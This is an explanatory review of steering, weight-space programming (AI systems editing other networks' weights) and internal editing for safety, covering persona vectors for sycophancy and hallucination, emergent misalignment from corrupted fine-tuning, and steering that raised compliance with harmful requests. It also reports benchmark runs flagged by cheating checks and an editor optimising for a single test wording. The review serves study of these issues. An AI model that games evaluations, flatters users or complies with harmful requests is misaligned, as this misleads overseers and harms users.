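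SteerScope tests a related method, A-PSR, which adjusts the steering strength for every token. At its best overall setting in the larger model, A-PSR still had a *D* of 0.12. S-PSR, a version that acts at only one layer, had a smaller intended effect and lost more relevance and fluency. Adjusting the strength therefore doesn't remove the trade-off, although SteerScope did not test systems that switch steering off completely for irrelevant requests.

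Better-designed steering methods have had the most encouraging results. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) introduces COAST, a method that looks for the least disruptive change that still moves the hidden state far enough along the chosen direction. The paper reports a better trade-off between steering effect and lost ability.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, go further by replacing one of the model's MLP layers with a transcoder, a wider layer that does the same job using only a few features at a time, which should reduce overlap between concepts. They train it so that steering changes the target behaviour but not responses to harmful requests. The target was willingness to accept correction, a desirable trait for safety. When they steered the original models towards it with a simple learned direction, the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 complied with 42.5% of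 harmful requests and the 12-billion-weight version with 35.0%. With the new layer, these figures fell to 14.4% and 12.9%, and steering worked about as well or better.

Those requests came from collections the team had not used in training, so the protection extended beyond the training examples. But the method loses much of steering's appeal because it requires training a new layer. It also requires examples of whatever the developer wants to protect, and Ong's results suggest that a single direction can affect dozens of behaviours.

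## Can one AI system repair another by rewriting its weights?

One AI system can sometimes repair another by rewriting its weights, but the largest gains so far came from removing a fault that stopped a model from finishing its answers. Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced the technique, called weight-space programming, in a blog post on 2 November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. In their experiments, GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, read, repaired and wrote the weights of other networks.

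*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) defines weight-space programming as a general-purpose language model reading and writing a network's weights directly. The model follows instructions in ordinary language and doesn't use gradient descent or any other optimizer. It has to work out what is wrong, choose which weights to change and decide how to change them, whereas ROME applies one formula to every fact, and a person supplies the fact.

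### A car and a language model

Takehi's team reported two successful repairs, both described in a replication of their study, *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026). The simpler one involved a network of 171,664 weights that drove a simulated car into a ramp, where it stalled. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. The edit added a separate path through a few units in each layer that switches off once the car has cleared the ramp. The original network drives the rest of the way.

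The second repair was on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its roughly 800 million weights are far too many to print in a prompt, so Astra worked in a Python environment where it could load, calculate with and overwrite them. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Astra also had practice problems from two mathematics collections, GSM8K and MATH. It could have Qwen answer batches of these, up to 50 times, and see what went wrong.

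Qwen reasons at length before it answers and tended to get stuck repeating itself. Of the first 96 answers, 85 ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra traced the repetition to a direction that MLP layers 15 and 19 write into the hidden state. In the second matrix of an MLP layer, each column holds what one unit adds to the hidden state when it is active. Astra subtracted the direction from 64 columns in each of the two layers. Each column has 1,024 weights, so this changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The edit resembles permanently removing a behaviour's direction, except that it changed a few columns instead of every matrix that writes to the hidden state.

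Qwen's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that the successful session took about 20.3 hours. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* (2026) reports that Takehi's team published complete logs of their experiments, including the instructions, the code that Astra ran and the edited networks.

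Takehi's team also tried to improve the mathematics of Gemma 3 270M, an even smaller model that rarely loops. Astra made four attempts with different numbers of practice batches, and the best raised the model's MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7%. Gemma's mistakes were ordinary errors in arithmetic and algebra, and iXBT (2026) reports that they had no single local cause that an edit could remove. The team concluded that the technique can remove an obstacle to abilities a model already has, but may not be able to create abilities it lacks.

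### How much was there to repair?

Kundu's measurements support that conclusion. Every MATH-500 answer that the unedited Qwen finished was correct. Its score was low because it finished so few answers, probably only those to the easiest problems.

Qwen's looping rate also depends on settings that anyone running the model can change. A language model gives each possible next token a score *z* and picks a token with probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. A lower temperature favours the top-scoring token more strongly, which makes exact repetition more likely. Takehi's team used a temperature of 0.6, which the developer recommends for reasoning tests. Kundu found that the unedited model scored 19.6% at 1.0, the recommended temperature for general tasks.

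Qwen's standard template also turns off its long reasoning. With long reasoning off, none of 256 answers to four easy problems hit the length limit. The repair is still impressive, since changing the temperature alone left the score far below 48.1%. But someone who only wanted the model to finish its answers could have tried easier fixes first.

### Sixteen searches for an edit

*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such edits work. It reports 16 searches with Astra as the editor, covering seven benchmarks and two models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

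Astra starts a search with the model's weights, practice questions and a Python workspace with no internet access. It can run code up to 300 times and make 50 requests to the model. In each request, the model either writes up to 512 answers or reads text that Astra supplies, which lets Astra examine the model's activations and the probabilities it gives to each token.

The rules forbid Astra to use gradients or to imitate the model's calculations in its own workspace. Astra also can't edit the output layer or the final scaling step before it, or multiply a whole matrix by a constant, because such changes affect everything the model writes and the team wanted repairs of specific faults. The instructions tell Astra to diagnose the failure, check that changing a component has the predicted effect, and keep an edit only if it clearly helps on fresh practice questions. Astra submits either its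 edit or the original weights, and the team scores the model on a held-out test.

The search that gained most in mathematics began by testing the small Qwen model on 128 practice problems. The model got 19 right and ran out of tokens on 111. Astra used its next requests to weaken or remove attention heads and MLP units, which raised the score on a set of 48 questions from 6 to at most 10. Redirecting one unit in the last layer cut the score to 1. On the twelfth request, Astra tried another unit in the same layer, number 507, and the score rose to 18.

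The final edit was

*W*′ = *W* − *ue*ᵀ,

where *e* is a list with a 1 in position 507 and zeros everywhere else. Like ROME's update, this is one column times one row, but it changes only what a single unit adds to the hidden state. If the unit's activation is *a*, the layer's output changes by −*au*. To build the direction *u*, Astra averaged the output layer's entries for five words of doubt, such as "Wait" and "Maybe". It subtracted the average for eight words that move an argument along, such as "Therefore" and "Next", and scaled the result to length one. A positive activation in unit 507 therefore now makes words of doubt less likely and words of progress more likely.

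Astra compared the edit with controls on the same 48 questions. The edit gave 20 correct answers, a random direction of the same length gave 10, and the reversed direction at half strength gave none. With only one random direction and 48 questions, this is weak evidence that the exact direction matters. The evidence that the edit helps is much stronger. On 1,152 fresh practice questions, correct answers rose from 126 to 484, and only 19 questions went from right to wrong. The edit, which changed 1,023 weights, also raised the MATH-500 score from 8.35% to 37.80%. On 64 harder competition problems, the model got none right before or after the edit.

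Two more searches for a mathematics edit in the same model gained 5.00 and 27.30 points. Both changed the same matrix as the first search, but they changed about 1.0 million and 2.0 million weights, so changing more weights did not produce a better repair. The 5.00-point gain may be partly due to that search's instructions, which initially told it to focus on loops and which the team broadened only after 46 of its 50 requests.

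### When to leave a model alone

In six of the 16 searches, Astra kept the original weights. One of these was the mathematics search for the 9B model, where a candidate edit raised the practice score from 54.69% to 84.38% but lowered the MATH-500 score by 0.35 points. The 9B model already answered 97.70% of MATH-500 correctly, so it had very little room to improve. The practice score was also the best of many attempts, and picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates the gain.

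Astra was probably right to discard all six candidate edits. Hu and colleagues ran them on the held-out tests, and the score changes ranged from a loss of 1.11 points to a gain of 1.01. In several of these searches, the early gain had disappeared on new questions before Astra discarded the edit. In the 9B model, for example, an edit for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, first gained 6.25 points, but on a larger batch of practice questions, correct answers fell from 261 to 259 out of 360.

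The ten edits that Astra did keep were much more useful in the small model than in the large one:

| Test | Change in Qwen3.5-0.8B | Change in Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | +29.45, +5.00 and +27.30 | kept original |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | +36.72 | +1.85 |
| Scientific calculation (SciBench) | +17.11 | +3.03 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | +4.42 | kept original |
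| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 0.00 | +1.54 |

Astra also kept the original weights of both models for the other two benchmarks, on medicine and general knowledge. The 9B model's gain in programming is one more solved task out of 65. Except for mathematics in the small model, Hu's team ran only one search for each model on each benchmark, so a second search could easily have turned out differently.

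### Claude repairs the same model

Kundu repeated the Qwen repair with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same tests and temperature as Takehi's team. Kundu wrote down the grading rules in advance and ran one session for each practice budget. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Editor | Practice batches allowed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Answers at length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Takehi's test) | – | 7.9 | 13.8 | 21.0 | 93.0 |
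| Astra | 10 | 12.3 | 25.7 | 49.0 | 87.2 |
| Astra | 25 | 14.1 | 25.1 | 39.9 | 86.4 |
| Astra | 50 | 48.1 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 33.1 |
| None (Kundu's test) | – | 6.7 | 11.6 | 22.2 | 93.3 |
| Claude | 10 | 51.4 | 67.4 | 48.9 | 39.1 |
| Claude | 25 | 55.2 | 64.8 | 43.6 | 28.8 |
| Claude | 50 | 58.1 | 68.2 | 54.2 | 32.7 |

Claude did better on MATH-500 with 10 batches than Astra did with 50. But Claude also received average activations from every layer with each batch, which Takehi's post does not mention giving to Astra, so the comparison isn't fair. Claude did not improve Gemma 3 270M either. Its edit changed the score from 9.2% to 8.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

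Claude fixed the loops differently from Astra. In all three sessions, it shrank the final scaling step, which had the effect of multiplying every token's score by 0.6 or 0.68. Multiplying the scores by 0.6 has the same effect as raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0. The change also strengthened the test's penalty on tokens already used. Claude then made "Wait" less likely and the marker that ends the model's reasoning more likely. Hu's rules would have forbidden the change to the scaling step and the edits to the output layer that Claude made in two of the sessions.

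To see how much of the gain came from temperature, Kundu tested Qwen with only the scaling change. Its MATH-500 score rose to 21–22%, about a third of the full gain, and its GSM8K score rose by about half of its full gain. Most of the improvement in mathematics therefore came from the edits to particular words. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the scaling change produced nearly all of the gain, and any user could have achieved the same effect by changing the temperature setting.

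After the edits, 29% to 39% of answers still hit the length limit. Kundu found that only 1% to 7% of all answers ended in repetition, and most of the others that hit the limit were long, unfinished reasoning. Accuracy among finished answers fell from 100% to between 77% and 85%, because the edited model now finished harder problems too.

Each of Claude's sessions on Qwen cost less than four dollars in Claude usage fees, and the shortest took 1.8 hours. Each batch of practice answers also needed 8 to 10 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. Neither Kundu nor Hu's team compared their edits with fine-tuning on the same practice problems, so it's unclear whether editing was the cheaper way to stop the loops.

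### Repair or replacement?

Kundu also gave Claude two failing control networks, with five attempts at each and no chance to test an edit. One had to drive a car up a hill so steep that the car must first swing back and forth to build up speed. The network always pushed right and never reached the top. Each of the five edits got the car to the top in at least 99.9% of 1,024 test runs. The other controlled a lunar lander, which hovered until time ran out. Claude's edits made it land in the target area in 68% to 86% of runs, and three of the five beat a standard hand-written controller.

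Most of these edits replaced the network's behaviour instead of correcting it. For the car, Claude wrote in the well-known rule of pushing in whichever direction the car is already moving. For the lander, it rebuilt the standard controller inside the network from memory. In nine of the ten edits, it cut off the trained units altogether. By contrast, Astra's repair of the car at the ramp had left the original network to drive most of the way.

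This difference doesn't seem to be a fixed habit of either model. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study by Lehmann in which Astra rebuilt a game-playing network and Claude Opus 5.5 made small edits. Replacement may be fine for a user who only needs the car to reach the top. It is less useful for a large language model, because nobody could write a substitute by hand.

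Repairs also depend on the evidence a fault leaves behind. In *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, Aluguvelly (2026) deliberately damaged two models that answer questions about pictures. Astra restored most of the damaged weights to their exact original values, but it largely failed once Aluguvelly used rounding to remove traces the damage had left in how the weights were stored. Successful edits may not reflect any understanding of the network.

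### Do repairs carry over to other tasks?

A repair made for one task often helps with others, at least when the same fault affects both. Hu's team tested the small Qwen model that had the 1,023-weight mathematics edit on other tasks, without changing it further. It gained 3.03 points on GPQA, 12.18 on IFEval and 20.10 on SciBench, but nothing on SciCode. The edit Astra had made specifically for SciBench produced a smaller gain there, of 17.11 points.

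The edit for following instructions carried over less evenly. It raised MATH-500 from 8.35% to 21.40%, but SciBench only from 1.38% to 3.28%. In the 9B model, the IFEval edit scored slightly higher on SciBench than the SciBench edit did, and the SciBench edit scored slightly higher on IFEval than the IFEval edit did. Some other transfers lowered scores. The large gains most likely came from changing a general habit, such as endless rechecking, that had held the model back in several subjects. An edit that taught the model mathematics would have been less likely to improve its instruction-following.

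Sato (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology*, looked more closely at what improves. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the small Qwen model ten separate times, using 50 practice problems in computational biology. Qwen could run Python while solving them, so Sato could compare the values it computed with the answers it gave. On 50 new problems, the first four edited versions gave 100 correct answers in 600 tries, compared with 64 for the original. The other six gave 154 in 900, compared with 96 for the original.

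For the first four versions, Sato examined the 64 cases in which only the edited model was right. In most of them (36), the original model had computed the correct value but never submitted it as an acceptable answer. In one of these, the original found the right reaction rate but kept recalculating until it had used all 12 of its allowed code runs, while the edited model submitted the same value after three. In 13 cases, the edited model fixed the calculation itself, for example by dividing counts by their total before computing an entropy.

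Finishing more often also meant giving more wrong answers, which rose from 29 to 153 across the same 600 tries. A wrong answer can be worse than none if the user cannot check it. On one problem about the melting temperature of DNA, correct final answers rose from 0 to 18 in 100 tries, but Qwen's code produced the correct value in 22 tries, down from 60.

The smallest of the first four edits changed 1,019 weights in one matrix, and the largest changed about 52 million in 24 matrices. The largest edit cut repeated runs of the same code from 459 to 51, while the smallest cut them only to 433. All four changed the second matrix of the last MLP layer, as Hu's three mathematics edits had, but Astra's original repair was in layers 15 and 19. Evidently, changes to different parts of the network can interrupt the same behavior.

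### Writing a task into the weights

Some edits improve a model beyond removing a fault. The tractor study describes work by Zhang and colleagues, who had Astra edit a robot controller with 3.6 billion weights. The controller's success rate when people reworded their instructions rose from 86.3% to 92.0% in simulation, but the gain did not transfer to physical robots.

Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested four leading models on a harder task. A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, and the four models had to change a target model's weights so that it could do the task without them. In most sessions, they measured how the examples shifted the target model's hidden state just before its answer, and wrote that shift into the weights. The edited models usually did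 as well as models that were given the examples or fine-tuned on them.

However, the edited models did worse when the wording of the prompt changed. One editor's results fell below fine-tuning once Skianis and Likas counted its unfinished sessions. When the editors could use only the given examples and could not write more, only the strongest kept up. The target models could already do these tasks with examples in the prompt, so even here the edits mainly made an existing ability easier to use.

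## Does the editing AI understand the network it edits?

When an editing AI successfully repairs a fault, it may have found the mechanism behind the fault and changed it, or it may have tried edits until a score rose and then written a plausible explanation. The difference matters because an editor that relies on trial and error will fix what its tests measure and may leave the fault in place in cases they don't cover.

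The published searches show both trial and error and some understanding. In the search that produced the largest gain in mathematics, Astra reached the decisive unit on its twelfth request, after several edits that did little. It then built a direction from words expressing doubt and words expressing progress, which required some idea of what was going wrong.

### Writing a network from scratch

Takehi's team also had Astra write whole networks in a single reply, without running any code. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated this in a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute, described in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. One task was Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. Astra received the game's source code and had to supply 20,486 weights.

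Its three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original experiment and 25 for a network that Takehi's team had trained by reinforcement learning. That network was probably a weak comparison, since networks with better-tuned training have scored about 679 on a similar version of the game. To rule out memorization, Goworek's team also asked for networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout that exist nowhere else. These networks averaged 515, while the network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version.

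Astra's networks look like translated computer programs. One has only 815 nonzero weights, and many of its units act as on/off switches. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues gave one such network to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and asked each to turn it back into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

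Earlier models could plan a strategy but could not translate it into a network. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but its networks scored about 31.

Recognising handwritten digits is harder because nobody can write down simple rules for it. Astra's digit networks averaged 50% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and training a network of the same size gives 97%, though both methods use thousands of example images and Astra saw none. Still, Astra's success at writing networks seems to depend on having a program to translate. It understands those networks because it designed them, but to repair a network it would have to understand one that nobody designed.

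### Reading a trained network

Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 can also look at a trained network's weights alone and name the game it plays. In the Turing team's tests, each was right 12 times out of 12, and both fell to chance when the team shuffled the weights. Willison (2026) reported success with a much smaller model in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*. Goworek's team found that model less consistent. It was right in 50 of 132 attempts (38%), compared with 17 of 116 (15%) on shuffled weights.

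Most of this information sits in the first layer. The games use a 10 × 10 grid with a separate, labelled input for each kind of object, so every first-layer weight belongs to a known square and a known kind of object. If an object never appears on a square during training, the weights for that object and square get no gradient and stay small. The software engineer Sean Goedecke showed that a few lines of code turn these weights into a heatmap where a person can see the paddle's row or the walls of a maze, and he concluded that language models are not superhuman at this.

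Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games outside the original experiment. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes where moles appear. An earlier, less trained network used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But Astra didn't work out that the "do nothing" action is what hits a mole. In another game, an asteroid dodges bullets from a spaceship. Astra described the layout well but never noticed that the ship fires the bullets.

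Astra did better in one of its three attempts at the third game, where the player stays on one row and the "up" and "down" actions fire shots. It reasoned that these actions had strong weights of their own although the player never moved up or down, so they must do something else, probably shoot. This is real reasoning about a mechanism, but Astra didn't work it out in the other two attempts.

A model given fewer labels may fill the gaps from memory. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers without class names. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of pictures in ten classes, Claude named the dataset and correctly found that the output weights separate vehicles from animals. When the experimenter changed the order of the classes, Claude still found the two groups, but it misidentified every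 pair of classes it interpreted because it used names from the standard order. It also guessed CIFAR-10 when given shuffled weights, though with less confidence. Most of these tests ran only once.

An editing AI that can run code and query the model can get far more information than one given only a list of weights. Matthew Honnibal, a software developer who called the original post misleading, pointed out that it uses "natively reading weights" for very different set-ups. Only three of its experiments relied on raw weights alone. Every experiment on a language model used Python, and the Qwen repair also involved running the model. The reading tests therefore provide little evidence about whether Astra understood Qwen's fault.

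### Fixed rules against an AI editor

A better test is to damage a model on purpose and compare an AI editor with simpler ways of choosing a repair. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues, 2026) did this with five small models and a task that required completing sentences with adjectives such as "hot" or "cold". The main experiment damaged two MLP layers by adding an unwanted direction to 64 columns in each.

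The AI editor saw the damaged model's answers and summaries of its weights and activations. It chose the layers, the number of columns, the strength and one of several recipes for estimating the unwanted direction. A program then removed that direction. The editor could score up to five candidate edits on practice questions. The table shows the percentage of held-out questions that each of three of the models answered correctly, averaged over three planted faults.

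| Method | SmolLM2 | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before damage | 75.0 | 70.3 | 76.6 |
| After damage | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One fixed rule | 74.5 | 66.1 | 54.2 |
| AI editor, first choice | 74.5 | 66.1 | 54.2 |
| AI editor, final choice | 74.5 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| Script that tries five edits | 74.5 | 66.1 | 75.5 |
| Automatic search using scores | 74.5 | 0.0 | 76.6 |

Before it saw any scores, the AI editor did exactly as well as the fixed rule. Seeing the scores then helped it on Qwen2.5, where it switched to another recipe after the first failed badly on one of the three faults. A script that tried five edits recovered nearly as much. In another experiment, which damaged attention as well as MLP layers, the script and the AI editor each raised average accuracy across the five models from 24.89% to 71.25%.

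The repair operation, which anyone could have used, therefore accounts for most of the success in these tests. But the AI editor had little chance to show understanding, because Bolla's team had already supplied a tool suited to the fault. In the original Qwen repair, by contrast, Astra had to come up with the operation itself.

Some faults are so conspicuous that finding them takes no reasoning. In *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, Yao (2026) wrote a procedure that compares the largest weight in each matrix with a typical one and cuts back extreme values. It needs no gradients or language model. On a small damaged network, the procedure succeeded in all five trials, while an open language model with 8 billion weights succeeded in one and another with 27 billion succeeded in four. On a damaged image model, the procedure again succeeded every time, and each language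 model succeeded in three of five trials.

Some of the failures in those trials happened because the language models had to write their own code. Yao therefore gave the 27-billion-weight model the same ready-made repair tools as the automatic procedure and hid the type of fault from both. The language model chose the right repair in 6 of 18 trials, and the procedure did so in 15 of 18. However, Yao had designed the procedure's rules with faults like these in mind, and did not test Astra or any other leading model.

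### Stopping the loops with a gradient

In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) compared Astra's repair of the small Qwen model with fine-tuning. Syed collected mathematics problems that Qwen had answered correctly with its long reasoning turned off, and used these answers to calculate a gradient for each weight. Syed then used ordinary training to change only the weights with the largest gradients.

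Changing 140 weights raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to 39.0% when answers could use at most 4,096 tokens. Changing 1,398 weights raised it to 42.9%, and 50 training examples and two minutes of training were enough to get close to that. When Syed trained 1,398 weights in random positions, the score was only 16.3%. But training 139,750 weights in random positions, slightly more than the number Astra changed, raised it to 43.4%. An edit can therefore change a tiny share of a model's weights and still be large enough that their location hardly matters, so the small size of Astra's edit is poor evidence that Astra diagnosed the problem precisely.

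Syed also worked out what the trained edit does. Many of the changed weights multiply activations that stay almost constant from token to token. If activation *c* has the average value μ, and training changes its column of weights by Δ, the layer's output changes by about

*b* = μ₁Δ₁ + μ₂Δ₂ + …

at every token. This amounts to steering with a fixed vector. When Syed added three such vectors to the unedited model, it was about as accurate as a model in which training had changed only these columns.

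Astra's edit works differently. On its 64 columns in each of two layers, it has the form

*W*′ = *W* − 6*uu*ᵀ*W*,

where *u* is a direction of length one. Subtracting the component along *u* once would remove it. Subtracting it six times leaves −5 times the original, so the edit reverses the signal and makes it stronger. This looks odd for a repair that is supposed to remove a loop, but these columns are only some of the places that write along *u*, and the reversed signal may cancel what the others add. In looping answers at layer 15, the edit cut the cosine between the hidden state and *u* from about 0.21 to 0.065.

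The direction *u* is the best evidence that Astra found something real. The units Astra edited write 40% to 56% more along *u* when Qwen is looping than when it finishes an answer. A blind search through hundreds of millions of weights would be very unlikely to find such a direction in 50 tries, so Astra must have used its measurements. It is harder to tell whether Astra knew why the direction mattered.

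With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1%, against 45.7% for Syed's trained edit of 1,398 weights. The trained edit was better with limits of up to 16,000 tokens, and at about 4,000 it scored 39.5% against 6.7%. It makes the model finish early, while Astra's lets the model reason for longer and still reach an answer. Adding a half-strength version of the 139,750-weight edit to Astra's gave 62.2%, more than either edit alone. Someone who only wants shorter answers could instead turn off the long reasoning, which scored 41.0% without any edit.

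### Can people read the edits?

Skianis and Likas compared editing with fine-tuning more broadly, in a study that taught models short tasks such as giving opposites or translating words. Finished edits averaged between 88.5% and 93.0% correct, depending on the editor, and four kinds of fine-tuning averaged between 86.5% and 88.2%. None of the differences was statistically reliable. They conclude that weight-space programming "adds legibility, not accuracy".

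The edits that were easiest to read changed a few MLP units. Each unit detects the format of the question and then adds a direction that makes the model perform the task. Skianis and Likas recognised this kind of structure in 47 of the 87 finished edits they examined, and tested those 47 by applying only the part they could read. That part kept at least 90% of the accuracy in 37 cases, and in 28 of these it was the whole edit. In five others, a unit of the expected kind was present, but the edit's effect came from other changes. Being readable is an advantage of some edits, but fewer than half of the 87 passed this test, so users can't count on it.

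The units also mainly detected a question format rather than a task, since they typically responded about two-thirds as strongly to the other tasks as to their own, and not at all to ordinary text. Accuracy after Claude Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13% when the question format changed. When Skianis and Likas told an editor that they would score it on four wordings, its average accuracy across them rose from 32% to 78%. The editors could evidently write broader edits, but had optimised for the one format they expected.

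A scripted copy of the editors' usual method averaged only 59%, which is evidence that a script could not do everything the AI editors did. The script failed at arithmetic and did badly at translation. When the method failed, the AI editors tried a different approach. In one case, Fable 5.1 found a wording of the past-tense task that the unedited model already answered correctly, then edited the model to treat the test's wording the same way.

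The claim about accuracy also has an exception. Working on a seven-billion-weight model, Gemini 4 calculated the length of every token in the vocabulary and wrote a rule for counting the letters in a word. The edited model was right 100% of the time, compared with 52.8% after LoRA fine-tuning. Like the Breakout networks, this was a program translated into weights. The edit changed nearly all of the model's weights, so it isn't very legible, and an attempt on a model twice the size reached only 16% accuracy.

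### Taking away trial and error

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tried to separate reasoning from trial and error. Their benchmark has 42 tasks, and a monitoring program limits how often an agent can run the network it is studying. On reading tasks, the agent can't run it at all. The benchmark also rearranges each network's internal coordinates without changing what the network computes, so an agent can't rely on remembering where things are in a public model. Scores run from 0 to 1 and fall if an edit damages other abilities.

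| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a network | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Writing a network | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Repairing a network | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

The editing AIs still did well at reading and writing without trial and error, but they were much worse at repair. GPT-6.1-sol's repair score excludes four tasks about reasoning loops because Marasini and colleagues did not run it on them. Opus scored above zero on three of the four.

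An editor that understood a network should be able to tell whether a fault is blocking an ability or the network never had it. The Claude models did no better than guessing at this. In the searches by Hu's team, Astra was good at deciding when to leave a model alone, but it could test its edits on fresh questions before deciding.

These scores probably understate what the models can do. The benchmark gave zero to any run that its cheating checks flagged, including 11 of Opus's 77, though nobody had reviewed the flagged runs. Also, for half of the tasks, the known solution used information the agents did not have.

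### An experiment that could settle it

Neel Nanda, a leading researcher on how networks work internally, commented on the original results that Astra is surprisingly capable of conventional interpretability research, which people do with code and experiments, and that nothing spooky is going on. This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that the editors have a special sense for weights or search blindly. For example, in 95 of the 138 runs that Skianis and Likas analysed, the editors used researchers' own terms for the direction they were looking for, although nobody had mentioned those terms to them.

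The AI researcher Fazl Barez told the Hindustan Times (*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*) that the ability probably emerged because Astra's training included earlier experiments led by people. Learning the skill this way would not make it less real, since human researchers also learn their methods from earlier work.

To separate understanding from search, researchers could plant several faults that all make a model loop but work in different ways. One group of editing AIs would see the real weights and activations but get no scores until they had submitted an edit. They would also have to predict which kinds of prompt the edit would fix. A second group would get a score after every attempt but see weight and activation summaries from a different model. An automatic search would choose from the same possible edits and get the same number of attempts.

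If the first group repaired the faults and predicted the results correctly, that would be strong evidence that they had found the mechanisms. If the second group and the automatic search did just as well, the scores alone could explain the repairs. Bolla's comparison of first and final choices is a small step towards this test, but the editor chose from a menu of ready-made repairs, so it is hard to tell what it worked out for itself.

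Results from image editing hint that scores can mislead an editing AI. In *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (2026), language models wrote programs to change how an image generator draws a concept, such as making its cats green. Astra's first programs did somewhat better than a conventional method on a combined measure of success with new scenes. Rewriting them raised an automatic score for how well the pictures matched the text, but the gain on the combined measure did not last.

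## Has internal editing made models safer?

Intervening on a model's internals has made small and medium-sized models safer on particular measures, sometimes by a lot. But most of the largest gains came from methods that use signals inside a model to guide its training. These methods either mix editing with training or are a different way to train. Published work on the most capable models uses steering mainly to test them before release, not to fix them.

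### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as malice, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a program can compute a trait's vector as a difference of averages, starting from only a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can monitor how strongly the vector is present, or subtract it to suppress the trait.

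*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for sycophancy and hallucination on three open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The original models showed these traits in 4–34% of cases, and subtracting the vectors reduced this to below 6%. The answers stayed coherent except in Llama 3.1 8B, where strong steering against hallucination cut the coherence score to 40%. This was an easy test because the traits were not very common to begin with.

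A harder test is to steer a model that bad training data has already corrupted. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding an honesty direction taken from the uncorrupted model raised honesty above its level before fine-tuning and lowered the rate of misaligned answers, but only partly restored the alignment of its answers.

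Ordinary retraining can work better than internal editing. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), fine-tuning a corrupted 4-billion-weight model on harmless examples reduced its misalignment score from 70.7 to 40.8, more than steering did.

A developer may not need a vector for the exact trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two models with ready-made vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. The best of these reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-made vector in one model and 98% as much in the other. The paper did not test whether the models kept their general abilities.

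### Adding a bad trait during training

Chen's team also proposed preventative steering, which adds the unwanted direction while the model trains and removes it afterwards. Training then changes the weights less, because the steering already supplies part of what the training data favours. Suppose the data favours answers with a reading of 5 along the sycophancy direction, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training changes the weights until they add 4. If steering adds 3 during training, the weights need to add only 1, and the reading is 2 once the steering stops.

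The same arithmetic predicts that steering away from a trait during training should make it worse. If the program subtracts 3, the weights have to supply 7, and the reading ends at 8. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment on a 7-billion-weight model in which steering away from a bad persona while training on harmful medical data raised broad misalignment from about 24% to 51%, while a random push of the same size lowered it. Each condition had only one training run.

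In Tang's audit, preventative steering fell well short of preventing the traits it targeted. Models trained on examples of a trait without steering showed it 89–100% of the time. At the highest steering strength, sycophancy fell to 27.9% in the Llama model, but only to 59.8% and 76.4% in the two Qwen models. Hallucination stayed between 70.0% and 94.6%. But scores on the MMLU exam changed little, varying by at most 2.1 points across the strengths tried for any one trait and model.

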